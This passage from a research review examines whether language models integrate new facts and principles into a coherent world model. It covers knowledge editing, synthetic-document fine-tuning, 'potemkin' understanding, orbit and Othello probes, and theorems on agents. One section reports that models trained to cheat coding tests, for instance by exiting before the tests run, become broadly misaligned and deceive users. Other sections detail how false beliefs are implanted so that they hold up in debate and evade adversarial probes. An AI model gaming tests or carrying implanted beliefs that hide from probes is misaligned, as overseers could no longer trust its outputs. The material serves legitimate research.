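These failures reflect the editing methods as much as the models. If a network stores a fact in both its lower and upper layers, as Wang's did, editing one copy leaves the other unchanged. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, found that edits in later layers generalised poorly, and that two-step questions could fail because later layers lacked the intermediate information they needed. When they made the edit redundantly, accuracy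 on two-step questions roughly doubled, rising by at least 15.5 percentage points. This somewhat harmed other facts and fluency. Edited models also tended to give the new answer where it did not belong.

Scores on this test can also be hard to compare. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) ran it on newer models with 100 edits, and between 18 and 99 passed the first check, depending on the model and method. Each score therefore covers a different set of facts.

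### Teaching a claim with thousands of documents

People usually learn that a museum has moved by reading about it, hearing others mention it and planning trips around it, rather than by having one entry in their memory replaced. Synthetic document fine-tuning imitates this by training a model further on many generated documents that treat a claim as true.

Slocum and colleagues compared this method with prompting and weight editing, using 24 false claims in four groups. The first group described events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. The second contradicted reports of recent events. The third contained subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The fourth contained blatantly false claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law instead of an inverse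 square law.

For each claim, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. A language model turned the description into 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on these, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive instructions and used the best. For weight editing, they split the description into single-sentence claims and used a recent method called AlphaEdit to edit each one into the model.

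They measured how deeply the model believed a claim in three ways:

- Generality is whether the claim affects distant questions and tasks. If the model has learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, does it use 450°F in code for a smart oven? Does it allow for hotter ovens when it describes safety rules for a commercial bakery, or makes a rough estimate of the bakery's maintenance budget?
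- Robustness is whether the claim survives a challenge. The researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false, asked it to find the error in a text containing the claim, and had another model argue against it for four turns.
- Internal similarity is whether the claim looks like genuine knowledge in the model's activity. One probe learned to separate true from false statements on general knowledge. A stricter, adversarial probe learned from other implanted claims, some true and some false, and tried to pick out the false ones.

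| Measure | Prompting | Weight editing | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | Mostly succeeds | Mostly fails | Mostly succeeds |
| Robustness | Often gives way | Gives way | Mostly holds |
| Ordinary truth probe | Usually reads the claim as true | Performs poorly | Usually reads the claim as true |
| Adversarial probe | Detects the claim | Detects the claim | Misses most of the plausible claims |

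The ordinary probe classified prompted claims as true even though models often abandoned them under pressure, so passing it is weak evidence of belief. Failing the adversarial probe does not prove disbelief. For example, the generated documents used words for surprise unusually often, and the probe may have detected an effect of that wording.

Extra reasoning made little difference to claims learned from documents. The researchers let Qwen3-32B write up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning and told it to look for contradictions, but it changed its position in at most 10% of cases. It sometimes mentioned that 350°F was the usual advice and still chose 450°F. The researchers suggest that training in reasoning may not reward models for questioning what they already believe.

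### Claims that did not take

Blatantly false claims failed most often. After training on the inverse cube law, the model used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false. The model's knowledge was clearly fragmented, since both the new law and the old one were available and the task determined which one it used.

Training was more likely to succeed when the original model found a claim plausible. Before training, the researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the false answer. That probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility worked less well. The blatantly false claims also needed more documents, and more varied ones.

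This resistance doesn't necessarily show integration. A model might reject a replacement for the inverse square law because it has connected the law to orbits, tides and satellites, or only because it has read the correct law thousands of times. Researchers could test these explanations by comparing old facts that appear equally often in training data but differ in how many other facts depend on them. Slocum's four groups differ in both frequency and the number of dependent facts, so they don't allow this comparison.

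Another result suggests that models do not weigh new claims against everything they know. The researchers put a warning at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. When asked, the model easily recognised that such documents were untrustworthy, but training on them still implanted the more plausible claims about as well as before. It implanted only the blatantly false claims less well.

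### Is the model only playing along?

A model might answer as if a claim were true because it has learned to pretend that it is. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, tested this with the claim that honey spoils quickly. The author simply told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend the claim was true, and the model scored 100% on all four measures of belief from earlier work on synthetic documents. It still scored about 100% when the author added instructions meant to expose a false belief.

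Slocum and colleagues got a different result when they tried the same instruction on their own claims. The model told to pretend did well on ordinary questions but badly when told to scrutinise its reasoning, while the model trained on documents mostly stuck to the claims. They also trained a model on conversations in which it had been told to pretend, and it stopped asserting the claim once they removed the instruction. This is good evidence that document training does more than teach a model to play a role, at least for plausible claims. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) still describes role-play and sensitivity to context as unresolved problems for beliefs implanted this way.

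The LessWrong author then tried a higher-stakes claim, that bleach is an effective sports drink, and asked questions in which a user was clearly about to drink it. The model trained on documents rarely endorsed drinking it, and even the pretending model did so only 20% of the time. However, the author had used 10,000 documents instead of 40,000, and a commenter suspected that some of them contradicted the claim. The document-trained model had also done poorly on some of the ordinary measures, so it had probably never learned the claim well.

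### Beliefs that do not guide later learning

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a more serious limit by looking at what a model learned next. When models learn to cheat on coding tests, for instance by ending a program before the tests run, they can become broadly misaligned and start to deceive users or help with harmful requests. A prompt during training that describes cheating as acceptable can prevent this broader misalignment. Jose and Stastny tried to put the same message into the model's weights by training it on about 56,000 documents that present cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws.

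The model passed tests adapted from Slocum's. It defended the new view in debate and judged its own cheating more favourably. But when the researchers trained it to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its training runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined scale where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. The old link between cheating and bad behaviour apparently still affected what the model learned, although the model no longer expressed that link when discussing cheating.

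Documents could create a new link, however. When a model was trained on documents describing cheating models as judging actions by their consequences, and then learned to cheat, it gave more answers based on consequences to ethical questions. Jose and Stastny conclude that the method adds associations more easily than it overrides existing ones. They used one model and one set of coding problems, and their documents contained very little text compared with the model's original training data. "Cheating is acceptable" is also partly a value, so a purely factual claim might behave differently.

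In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used implanted beliefs to study models' motives. At first, models reliably stated a belief when asked but often failed to use it, even in ordinary tasks. The researchers improved this by leaving out the ordinary web pages and a prefix that Slocum's team had put on every document, but models still seldom recalled the belief in some settings.

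### Facts that should have stayed the same

Slocum's team had included the web pages and the prefix because, without them, a model kept bringing up the new claim in unrelated conversations. For example, after learning a false story about the approval of a drug for the disease ALS, a model might mention the drug when someone asked about careers in health policy.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found wider damage after teaching Qwen3-14B five false claims. They tested whether the model could still tell real things, such as penicillin, from invented ones that the training documents never mentioned, such as a drug called tavoxidine. They also measured how decisively it preferred one thing to another. They compared the usual method, which trains the finished chat model, with one they call grafting, which trains the base model (the version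 before chat training) and adds the resulting change in weights to the chat model.

| Version of the model | Belief in the false claims | General ability | Gap between real and invented things | Decisiveness of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the claims | 10 | 79 | 87 | 65 |
| Usual method | 93 | 64 | 67 | 31 |
| Grafting | 82 | 78 | 81 | 60 |

Grafting instilled the claims a little less strongly, but that doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers stopped the usual training early, at a belief score of 84, the gap between real and invented things was only 60. Most of the damage therefore comes from training a finished chat model this way, and changing a fact doesn't inevitably cause it.

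Other work suggests that narrow training makes a model less stable in general. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that training on false claims made a model's confidence in other statements, both true and false, less extreme. Training on mathematics also changed the pattern of confidence, so falsehood may not be the only cause. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that models with narrow extra training often took incompatible positions when researchers sampled their answers repeatedly, while leading models rarely did.

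This affects the measures of depth because if training makes a model mention a claim everywhere, or treat many kinds of invented things as real, some of its answers to distantly related questions will change for reasons other than inference.

### Did the documents spell out the consequences?

A model may also answer a distantly related question correctly because it has read the answer. Slocum's team generated their documents from descriptions that included possible implications of each claim. One described a fictional discovery that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. It said high-frequency trading firms had built the discovery into their algorithms and a hedge fund had improved its predictions as a result. The team then asked the model to improve a high-frequency trading algorithm. The model recommended using the discovery and cited the fictional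 researcher behind it. It applied what it had learned in a new format, but it had to infer very little.

Other results are harder to explain this way. A model that had learned the false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers were to find exoplanets. But some of the 40,000 documents on gravity may well have discussed planets, and nobody can rule that out without searching them.

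Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents while keeping their number at 40,000. A model trained only on paraphrases of the original description did about as well on direct questions as one trained on varied documents, but much worse on distant ones. They conclude that variety forces the model to integrate the claim with what it already knows. But varied documents are also more likely to state particular consequences, so the model could also have learned those consequences directly from the text. Lampinen's experiments showed that a model can learn connections from training text in which another model has already written them out.

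The most direct control is to choose some consequences in advance, remove every document that states or hints at them, and test the model on those consequences. Højmark's team did something similar for behaviour. Their documents described what various authorities preferred but contained no examples of a model acting on those preferences, so the trained model had none to imitate. They also trained paired models on opposite claims, which helps to separate the effect of a claim from the effect of training on many documents about its subject.

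Researchers can also make the answer depend on a second fact that the documents never mention. The commenter on the bleach experiment suggested teaching a model that uranium is lighter than air, then asking whether it is safe to jump off a building on a uranium surfboard. With the cake claim, researchers could separately teach one model that an invented oven reaches only 400°F and a paired model that it reaches 500°F, then ask both whether the oven can bake a cake. If the answers differ as they should, the models must have combined the oven's temperature with the cake claim. The models should answer without written reasoning, so that they can't combine the facts in the context.

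Comparing different beliefs can also show whether an effect is specific to one of them. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) used reactions to instil beliefs such as being worthless or worthy, and assigned behavioural tests to particular beliefs in advance. In four of its sets of results, models that believed they were worthless were 12.5 to 15.3 percentage points less likely to state a need of their own than models that believed they were worthy. For two other pairs of negative and positive beliefs, the difference was only 3.9 to 7.9 points. But negative beliefs of any kind affected confidence and persistence, so those changes are little evidence of what follows from a particular belief.

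Finally, after a model has learned that cakes bake at 450°F, researchers could train it on documents that correct only the temperature. If the model had inferred hotter ovens and higher maintenance costs from the temperature, its answers about ovens and maintenance should return to normal too. If it had learned them as separate facts, it might give the right temperature but still predict hotter ovens and higher maintenance costs.

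## Do models apply the principles they can state?

Using a new baking temperature only requires a model to put one number in the right places, while a principle, such as the rule behind a rhyme scheme, applies to endless new cases. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-4o, released in 2024. The model correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but when filling a gap in such a poem, it chose "soft" to rhyme with "out". It then correctly judged that its poem did not rhyme. One woman with Williams syndrome had almost the opposite problem, as she could sort living from lifeless things but could not explain the difference.

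Mancoridis and colleagues call such a failure a potemkin, after the fake villages that were supposedly all façade.

### Why an exam for people may not suit a model

A teacher can't check every haiku a student might write, but people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. A student who thinks the middle line has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions expose the mistake.

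Mancoridis and colleagues make this exact. An interpretation f of a concept is a rule that marks each possible definition or example as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. Let F be the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A small set of questions S is a "keystone" if, for every f in F,

if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Anyone whose interpretation belongs to F and who answers every question in S correctly must therefore understand the concept. A model's interpretation may fall outside F, in which case it could agree with f* on every question in S and still differ from it elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams designed for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

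An exam would still test a model's understanding if the model misunderstood concepts in ways that no person does, as long as each misunderstanding led to a wrong answer on the exam. But nobody has a list of the ways models can misunderstand a concept, so researchers have to test uses of the concept that the exam leaves out.

### Right definitions, wrong examples

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. A model that defined a concept correctly then had to judge whether examples fit the concept, write an example that met extra conditions, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit. In a separate consistency test, models wrote examples and non-examples of each concept and later had to say which were which.

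| Model | Errors in judging | Errors in writing | Errors in editing | Disagreement with its own examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% |
| All seven models | 28% | 40% | 40% | not comparable |

The models made errors on 28% of the questions that asked them to judge examples, which Mancoridis and colleagues published as a rate of 0.55. They doubled the error rate because a model can get half of all yes-or-no questions right by guessing, so a rate of 1 means the model did no better than chance. In *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on LessWrong, a critic objects that the doubling inflates the numbers. Readers could easily take 0.55 to mean that the models failed on most questions, when they got nearly three quarters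 of them right.

The critic also points out that people can state a rule and fail to apply it. Many people, for example, can explain when to write "whom" and still get it wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated this objection and listed errors that they thought nobody who understood the concept would make, but they did not report how people scored on the same tasks.

The results for each subject suggest that the errors have more than one cause. DeepSeek-R1 misjudged 9% of the examples from game theory but 41% of those on psychological biases. The bias examples came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the correct answer was the majority opinion of three psychologists about the writer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed with the psychologists about 31% of these posts, yet experts accepted every example of a bias that it wrote or edited. It probably understood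 the biases, and some of the disagreement may reflect how hard it is to diagnose a stranger from one post.

In game theory, Gemini 2.0 Flash judged 82% of examples correctly but failed every time it had to write one. Some of the writing tasks were fiddly. One required a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (where no player can do better without another doing worse), which even a person who understood the concept perfectly would want to work out on paper.

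The critic on LessWrong considers the consistency test the most interesting part, but its result no longer held for newer models by the time the paper appeared. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time, while o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning, did so in under 2% of cases. A model can also be consistent without understanding a concept. Qwen2-VL rarely contradicted itself but was the worst of the seven models at judging examples, so it may have applied some wrong ideas consistently.

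In another test, models wrote new questions on a topic, answered them and graded the answers, including some in which they had deliberately planted an error. Even o3-mini was wrong about 33% of the time. But a model can fail this test by planting the error badly, even if it understands the topic. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and apparently no one has published a retest on current ones, so the rates are a poor guide to what today's models can do.

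### Four reasons for a wrong answer

A model that states a principle and then gets a case wrong may lack some other knowledge that the case requires. It may have the knowledge but fail to retrieve it, or retrieve it but apply it incorrectly. The test may also be unfair. Researchers can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time.

| Cause | Change to the test | Result that points to this cause |
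|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Put the missing facts in the prompt | The model succeeds with the facts but not with a hint |
| Failed retrieval | Name the relevant principle without explaining it | The hint is enough |
| Failed execution | Let the model write out its steps or use a calculator | The model had already chosen the right principle, and now applies it correctly |
| Unfair test | Give the same questions to people who understand the concept | They fail too, or disagree about the answers |

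A model that gives a correct definition may still lack knowledge. It may have memorised the definition without being able to use its terms, just as Stich's eight-year-old son could say that E = mc² without understanding it.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) provides a fairly clean case of failed execution. Qwen3 models acted as agents that had to follow rules when moving files. At every size tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, agents broke the rules less often when they wrote out their reasoning. Agents that did not write out their reasoning had information about the current state of the files but made less use of it. With the 8-billion-weight model, they checked that state about three times per episode, compared with about 1.6 times for agents that reasoned.

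### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Unlike GPT-4o, which could state the rule for a rhyme scheme, a network trained only on numbers can't state any principle. Researchers have to infer which principle it relies on, if any, from how it learns something new.

Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the shapes of their orbits. Newton explained the orbits with a law of gravity, which also solves problems unrelated to predicting positions. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) drew on this history in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting a sun and trained a network to predict each next position. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems that were not in its training data.

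To find out whether the network had anything like Newton's mechanics, they devised an inductive-bias probe. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to favour some rules over others when a few examples are compatible with many. Unlike an ordinary probe, this one doesn't read the network's internal activity. It works as follows:

1. The researchers choose a candidate world model and work out which state it assigns to each input. For Newton's mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
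2. They create many small training sets in which the answers depend only on the state. Here they made 100 sets of 100 examples.
3. They train a separate copy of the network on each set.
4. They give every copy the same new inputs and record the answers.
5. They compare the answers across copies. If the network learns in terms of the state, two inputs with similar states should get similar answers from one copy after another, and inputs with different states should not.
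6. They do the same with an ideal learner that receives the true state directly, which shows how closely the answers ought to match.

The orbit network did badly. It often gave similar answers for very different states, and different answers for similar ones.

The researchers also trained it further to predict the force of gravity. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

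where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. A computer search for a simple formula that fitted the network's predictions returned a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance plays no part. When a simple method that received the true state made the predictions, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

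Two of the checks by Vafa and colleagues are strong evidence that the network didn't fail just because it never received the masses. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but a small planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so nobody could work it out from the planet's positions. In the first check, they scaled the forces on each planet in our solar system so that its mass made no difference, and the network's predictions were still poor. In the second, they trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. The search then returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is no closer to the true law.

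Researchers ran a smaller test on three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and gave an output for ten of them, and the model had to fill in the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. But the prompt didn't mention that the outputs were forces, so the models may have failed to retrieve Newton's law even though they could easily have stated it. In the published prompt, the first two outputs both come to about 0.0212 when multiplied by the squared distance from the sun. Anyone who thought of gravity could have used that number to calculate the other outputs. A second prompt that mentioned gravity would have shown whether the models could do this.

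### Grouping positions by what can come next

Vafa and colleagues explored what networks use when they do not learn in terms of the true state. They studied networks trained on Othello, where the state is the board. They assigned each board a random yes or no, then measured how reliably a network gave the same answer for different sequences of moves that led to the same board, and how well it distinguished different boards. Their transformer scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

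The second score was 0.63 for pairs of boards with different legal moves but only 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the whole board, it often got some discs wrong without changing the legal moves. They concluded that the networks tend to group boards by which moves can come next.

A network that groups positions this way can still have a real map. A score of 0.46 means the network still kept apart many boards with the same legal moves. The Manhattan taxi network stores intersections with the same legal turns close together, but it still uses its map of them. In *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, published in Communications of the ACM, the philosopher Ben Levinstein similarly describes language models as having partial world models that work alongside shallower rules of thumb.

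Another of Vafa's experiments supports this reply. The researchers trained networks to predict which colour had more discs on the board, which can't be determined from the legal moves. A transformer that had first learned to predict Othello moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. The first network must have had useful information about the board, yet the untrained one did at least as well on the inductive-bias probe, with scores of 0.71 and 0.84.

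The random labels may explain part of this. A network loses points if it treats two boards as similar because they differ by only one disc, although that is a sensible way to learn about real boards. But networks with better probe scores tended to learn the new board questions better, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97. The probe seems to measure something useful, but a low score doesn't show that a network has no map.

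### Structures that stay unused in the context

Language models can also form a map from the text they are given and then fail to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave models long sequences of unrelated words. Each word had a hidden place on a grid, and the next word in the sequence always came from a neighbouring place. As the sequence went on, the models' internal activity for the words came to mirror the grid.

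Four open models could reliably continue the sequence with a valid neighbour when the sequence formed the start of their own reply. They struggled when the same sequence was in the user's message, separated from the answer by a few formatting tokens. Their internal map was at least as good in the second case, so a poorer map can't explain the difference.

In a harder task, the models had to infer a rule from a few examples, such as one that maps each word to the word two places below it, and apply it to a new word. On a four-by-four grid, they were right only about 40% of the time. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, some were right more than 75% of the time. This means they could often learn the rule but often failed to apply it to a layout they had worked out themselves. Lepori and colleagues found that the models' activity represented the layout less accurately for the example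 words than it had during the sequence, so the models had lost some of the layout by the time they needed it.

As of 2025, newer models had only partly overcome the problem for simple structures. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning, did better when the words were arranged in a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The Gemini models made almost no mistakes when given the coordinates, and they usually recognised the grid when asked to describe the structure.

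### Working out a hidden machine

An agent can learn a structure by asking questions instead of observing a long sequence. In *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*, Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026) had agents identify a hidden automaton, a simple machine that reads a string of letters, moves between a few internal states and accepts or rejects the string. An agent could ask whether the machine accepted a particular string or propose a complete machine. If the proposal was wrong, the agent received a string that one machine accepted and the other rejected.

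In one case the hidden machine accepted any string with at least one "b". Gemini 3.1 Pro first proposed a machine that accepts nothing and received the counterexample "bba". It then proposed one that accepts everything, received the counterexample "aaa", and proposed the correct machine on its third attempt.

| Learner | Success with 4–5 states | Success with 8–9 states |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 85% | At most 25% |
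| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning at some steps | 15% | At most 25% |
| Three models without reasoning | 0% | 0% |
| Classic algorithms | 100% | 100% |

Of the three models without reasoning, GPT-5.4 did no better on these machines than the much older Llama 3.3 70B.

Menaged and colleagues also separated two kinds of failure. If a standard algorithm could identify the machine from the answers an agent had collected, the agent had enough information but failed to draw the conclusion. If no algorithm could, the agent had asked the wrong questions. All the models failed in both ways, but the weaker ones mostly asked the wrong questions. After about 60 steps, roughly 20% of the questions from even the most careful model had answers that followed from what it had already learned.

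Textbooks describe algorithms that solve this task perfectly, and the models had probably processed such descriptions in training, but none of them followed one. However, the models could only query the machine. A model that could also write and run a program might have run the textbook algorithm, so the result is better evidence about unaided reasoning than about what models can achieve with ordinary tools.

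### The vegetarian who orders a cheeseburger

*Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice when a story contradicts itself, using 25 pairs of stories. In one pair, Mary has been a strict vegetarian for ten years in the first story and doesn't care what she eats in the second. In both, she later orders a cheeseburger.

A linear probe of a model's activity at the end of the critical sentence could tell whether it had read the coherent or incoherent version of a story, with 80% to 96% accuracy across six models. By the end of the story, accuracy had fallen to between 60% and 82%. The models' own judgements were even less accurate. When asked to rate coherence from 1 to 7, Qwen2.5 7B gave the coherent stories an average of 6.63 and the incoherent ones 6.61. The best model separated them by less than two points. Written reasoning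 helped little, and one model called a consistent story incoherent because a man exercised before and after his walks.

The probe might have picked up only surprise, since an order for a cheeseburger is unexpected after a page about a vegetarian. De Langis and colleagues checked this with a third version, in which a friend had mistaken Mary for a vegetarian, so the order was still unexpected but contradicted nothing. Probes told this version from the incoherent one only 41% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models therefore seem to have had little information about the contradiction itself, and the gap between what they represented and what they reported is smaller than it first appears. The largest of the six models had 72 billion weights, and the study included no leading commercial model.

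### Do explaining and executing run on separate pathways?

Zhang (2025) argues in *Comprehension Without Competence* that models can state principles they fail to apply because they explain and execute through separate, unconnected pathways. Zhang calls this "computational split-brain syndrome". For example, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o both said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, yet both could explain flawlessly how to compare decimals.

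Zhang's argument has three parts. First, a model represents a token such as "9.11" by averaging over its many uses, including dates and software versions, so it has no stable representation of the number. Second, its feed-forward layers can only approximate exact operations. Third, because the model is trained to predict the next token, it learns both instructions and calculations as text to continue, and nothing makes the instructions guide the calculations. Zhang concludes that the problem is "not a limitation of scale, training data, or prompting techniques".

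The behaviour is real, but the evidence for separate pathways is weak. It comes partly from t-SNE, which reduces many-dimensional data to a picture, and Zhang acknowledges that such pictures may miss relevant structure. Even if two kinds of text produce different patterns of activity in a model, the same parts of the network may process both. A double dissociation, in which disabling one part of the network mainly impairs explaining and disabling another mainly impairs calculating, would be stronger evidence, though Plaut's reading network shows that even this might not prove the pathways are separate.

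A simpler account, which requires no second pathway, would also fit. A model has processed thousands of explanations of how to compare decimals, so it can easily retrieve one. But to compare 9.9 with 9.11 without writing out the steps, it has to carry out the procedure internally, and it can fail because the order of software versions, where 9.11 comes after 9.9, biases it towards the wrong answer.

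Written reasoning, which feeds each step back into the network, also connects explaining a principle with executing it. Zhang cites a proof that this lets a network with a fixed number of layers compute more, and that with T written steps it can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. Zhang regards written steps as a workaround that doesn't fix the underlying fault, and sets aside models trained to reason this way.

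Two models trained to reason in writing, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, almost never contradicted themselves in Mancoridis's test, which counts against the broader claim. *Computation, Not Memory* found that agents that reasoned in writing improved sharply as they grew from 1.7 to 4 billion weights. A model that answers at once may still break a rule it can explain. Putting the model's own explanation in the prompt, just before the question, could show why. If the model then answers correctly, it had failed to retrieve the rule, and if it still answers wrongly, it can't apply the rule without writing down the steps.

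## Does pursuing goals well require a single, unified world model?

A model that can explain a rule but sometimes breaks it may still do well on an exam, where each question is separate. It should have more trouble pursuing a goal over many steps, because one mistake affects everything that follows. A system may therefore need an accurate world model to achieve many different goals. Barenholtz denies that brains need one, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that an agent can simply keep reacting to it. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals has learned a model of its environment, whatever its design.

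### What an agent's choices reveal

The theorem concerns an agent in a world with a finite number of states. In each state s, the agent chooses an action a, and the world then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The agent always knows which state it is in, the probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximately correct estimate of all these probabilities.

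The simplest goals are to reach a state or take an action now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can follow one another in a sequence, and a goal can also offer a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. An agent is competent up to depth n, with failure rate δ, if for every goal of that depth or less,

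chance that the agent succeeds ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance

An agent with δ = 0.5 must therefore succeed at least half as often as a perfect agent. The definition does not assume that the agent plans or has consistent preferences.

According to the theorem, anyone who can see which actions such an agent chooses for different goals can estimate each probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

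To see how this works, suppose that a door opens 70% of the time when a robot pushes it. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Turn on a red light, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times.
- Turn on a blue light, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times.

The robot can't change how often the door opens, so its choice of light is a bet.

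| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Blue |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Blue |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Red |

As we raise k, a perfect robot switches from blue to red at 7, so we estimate that the door opens 7/10 of the time. A robot with δ = 0.5 may choose the worse light if it has at least half the better light's chance of success. It could switch as early as 6, because 35% is more than half of 65%, or as late as 8, so our estimate will be between 0.6 and 0.8.

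A goal with ten pushes has a depth of 21, because the robot turns on the light and then goes through ten pushes and ten outcomes. For this robot, the formula limits the error to about 0.2 with ten pushes and about 0.02 with 1,000. Even an agent that often fails at very long goals must therefore have precise information about what its actions do. But it may miss rare events. If the door opened only once in 100 pushes, a perfect robot would make the same ten-push bets as it would if the door never opened.

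Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of this method on simulated agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the estimated probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those with 10,000. The method worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates an assumption of the theorem. However, these agents had a built-in world model and planned with it, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model, but not that an agent without a built-in one would form one.

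### What the theorem leaves open

Richens and colleagues say they have not shown how an agent uses its world model, or whether it plans with one. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an agent meets Shea's condition that the system must use the match between its internal structure and the world. The method also estimates one probability at a time. The bets about the door give no information about the lift, and one part of a network could handle the door while an unrelated part handled the lift.

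A second theorem shows that agents with only short-term goals don't need a world model. If every goal ends at the next step, the agent needs to know only which action is most likely to achieve it. A robot that knows pushing a door works better than pulling will push, whether pushing works 70% of the time or 7%. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent's choices in this setting put no limits on how likely its actions are to succeed.

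The robot also has to choose a light before it touches the door. If it could push the door 100 times first, it could start with no knowledge of the door and still bet well. Many AI agents can run a test or look something up before they commit to a choice, so their success may depend partly on what they can find out along the way.

Later work relaxes some of the theorem's assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that choose partly at random and can't fully observe their world. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, a perfect agent might not need to know anything about the underlying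 world. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, show that when an agent's world can restart, perfect performance on a rich enough set of goals requires a model that predicts the agent's observations.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) asks what agents that are competent only on average must remember. Suppose a door looks the same whether or not it is locked. After watching someone unlock it, an agent should expect a 90% chance that it will open, and after watching someone lock it, 10%. If the agent's memory doesn't distinguish these two histories, it has to make the same bet about whether the door will open after both, and will win 50% of the time on average instead of 90%. A competent agent must therefore remember the difference, but it can forget it if none of its goals depends on the lock.

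When an agent's goals fall into separate groups, it must keep the distinctions that each group requires. Nayebi calls this informational modularity. A single undivided memory that kept all the distinctions would also satisfy the theorem, so it supports neither a unified model nor a divided one.

### A street, a railway and three beliefs

Philosophers who study fragmentation start from the fact that people get by with inconsistent beliefs. David Lewis's best-known example, from *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), is three beliefs he once had about Princeton. He thought that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Lewis explained that his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, which guided him in different situations, and that no fragment contained all three. When he put the three together, he concluded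 that both the street and the railway ran roughly northeast–southwest.

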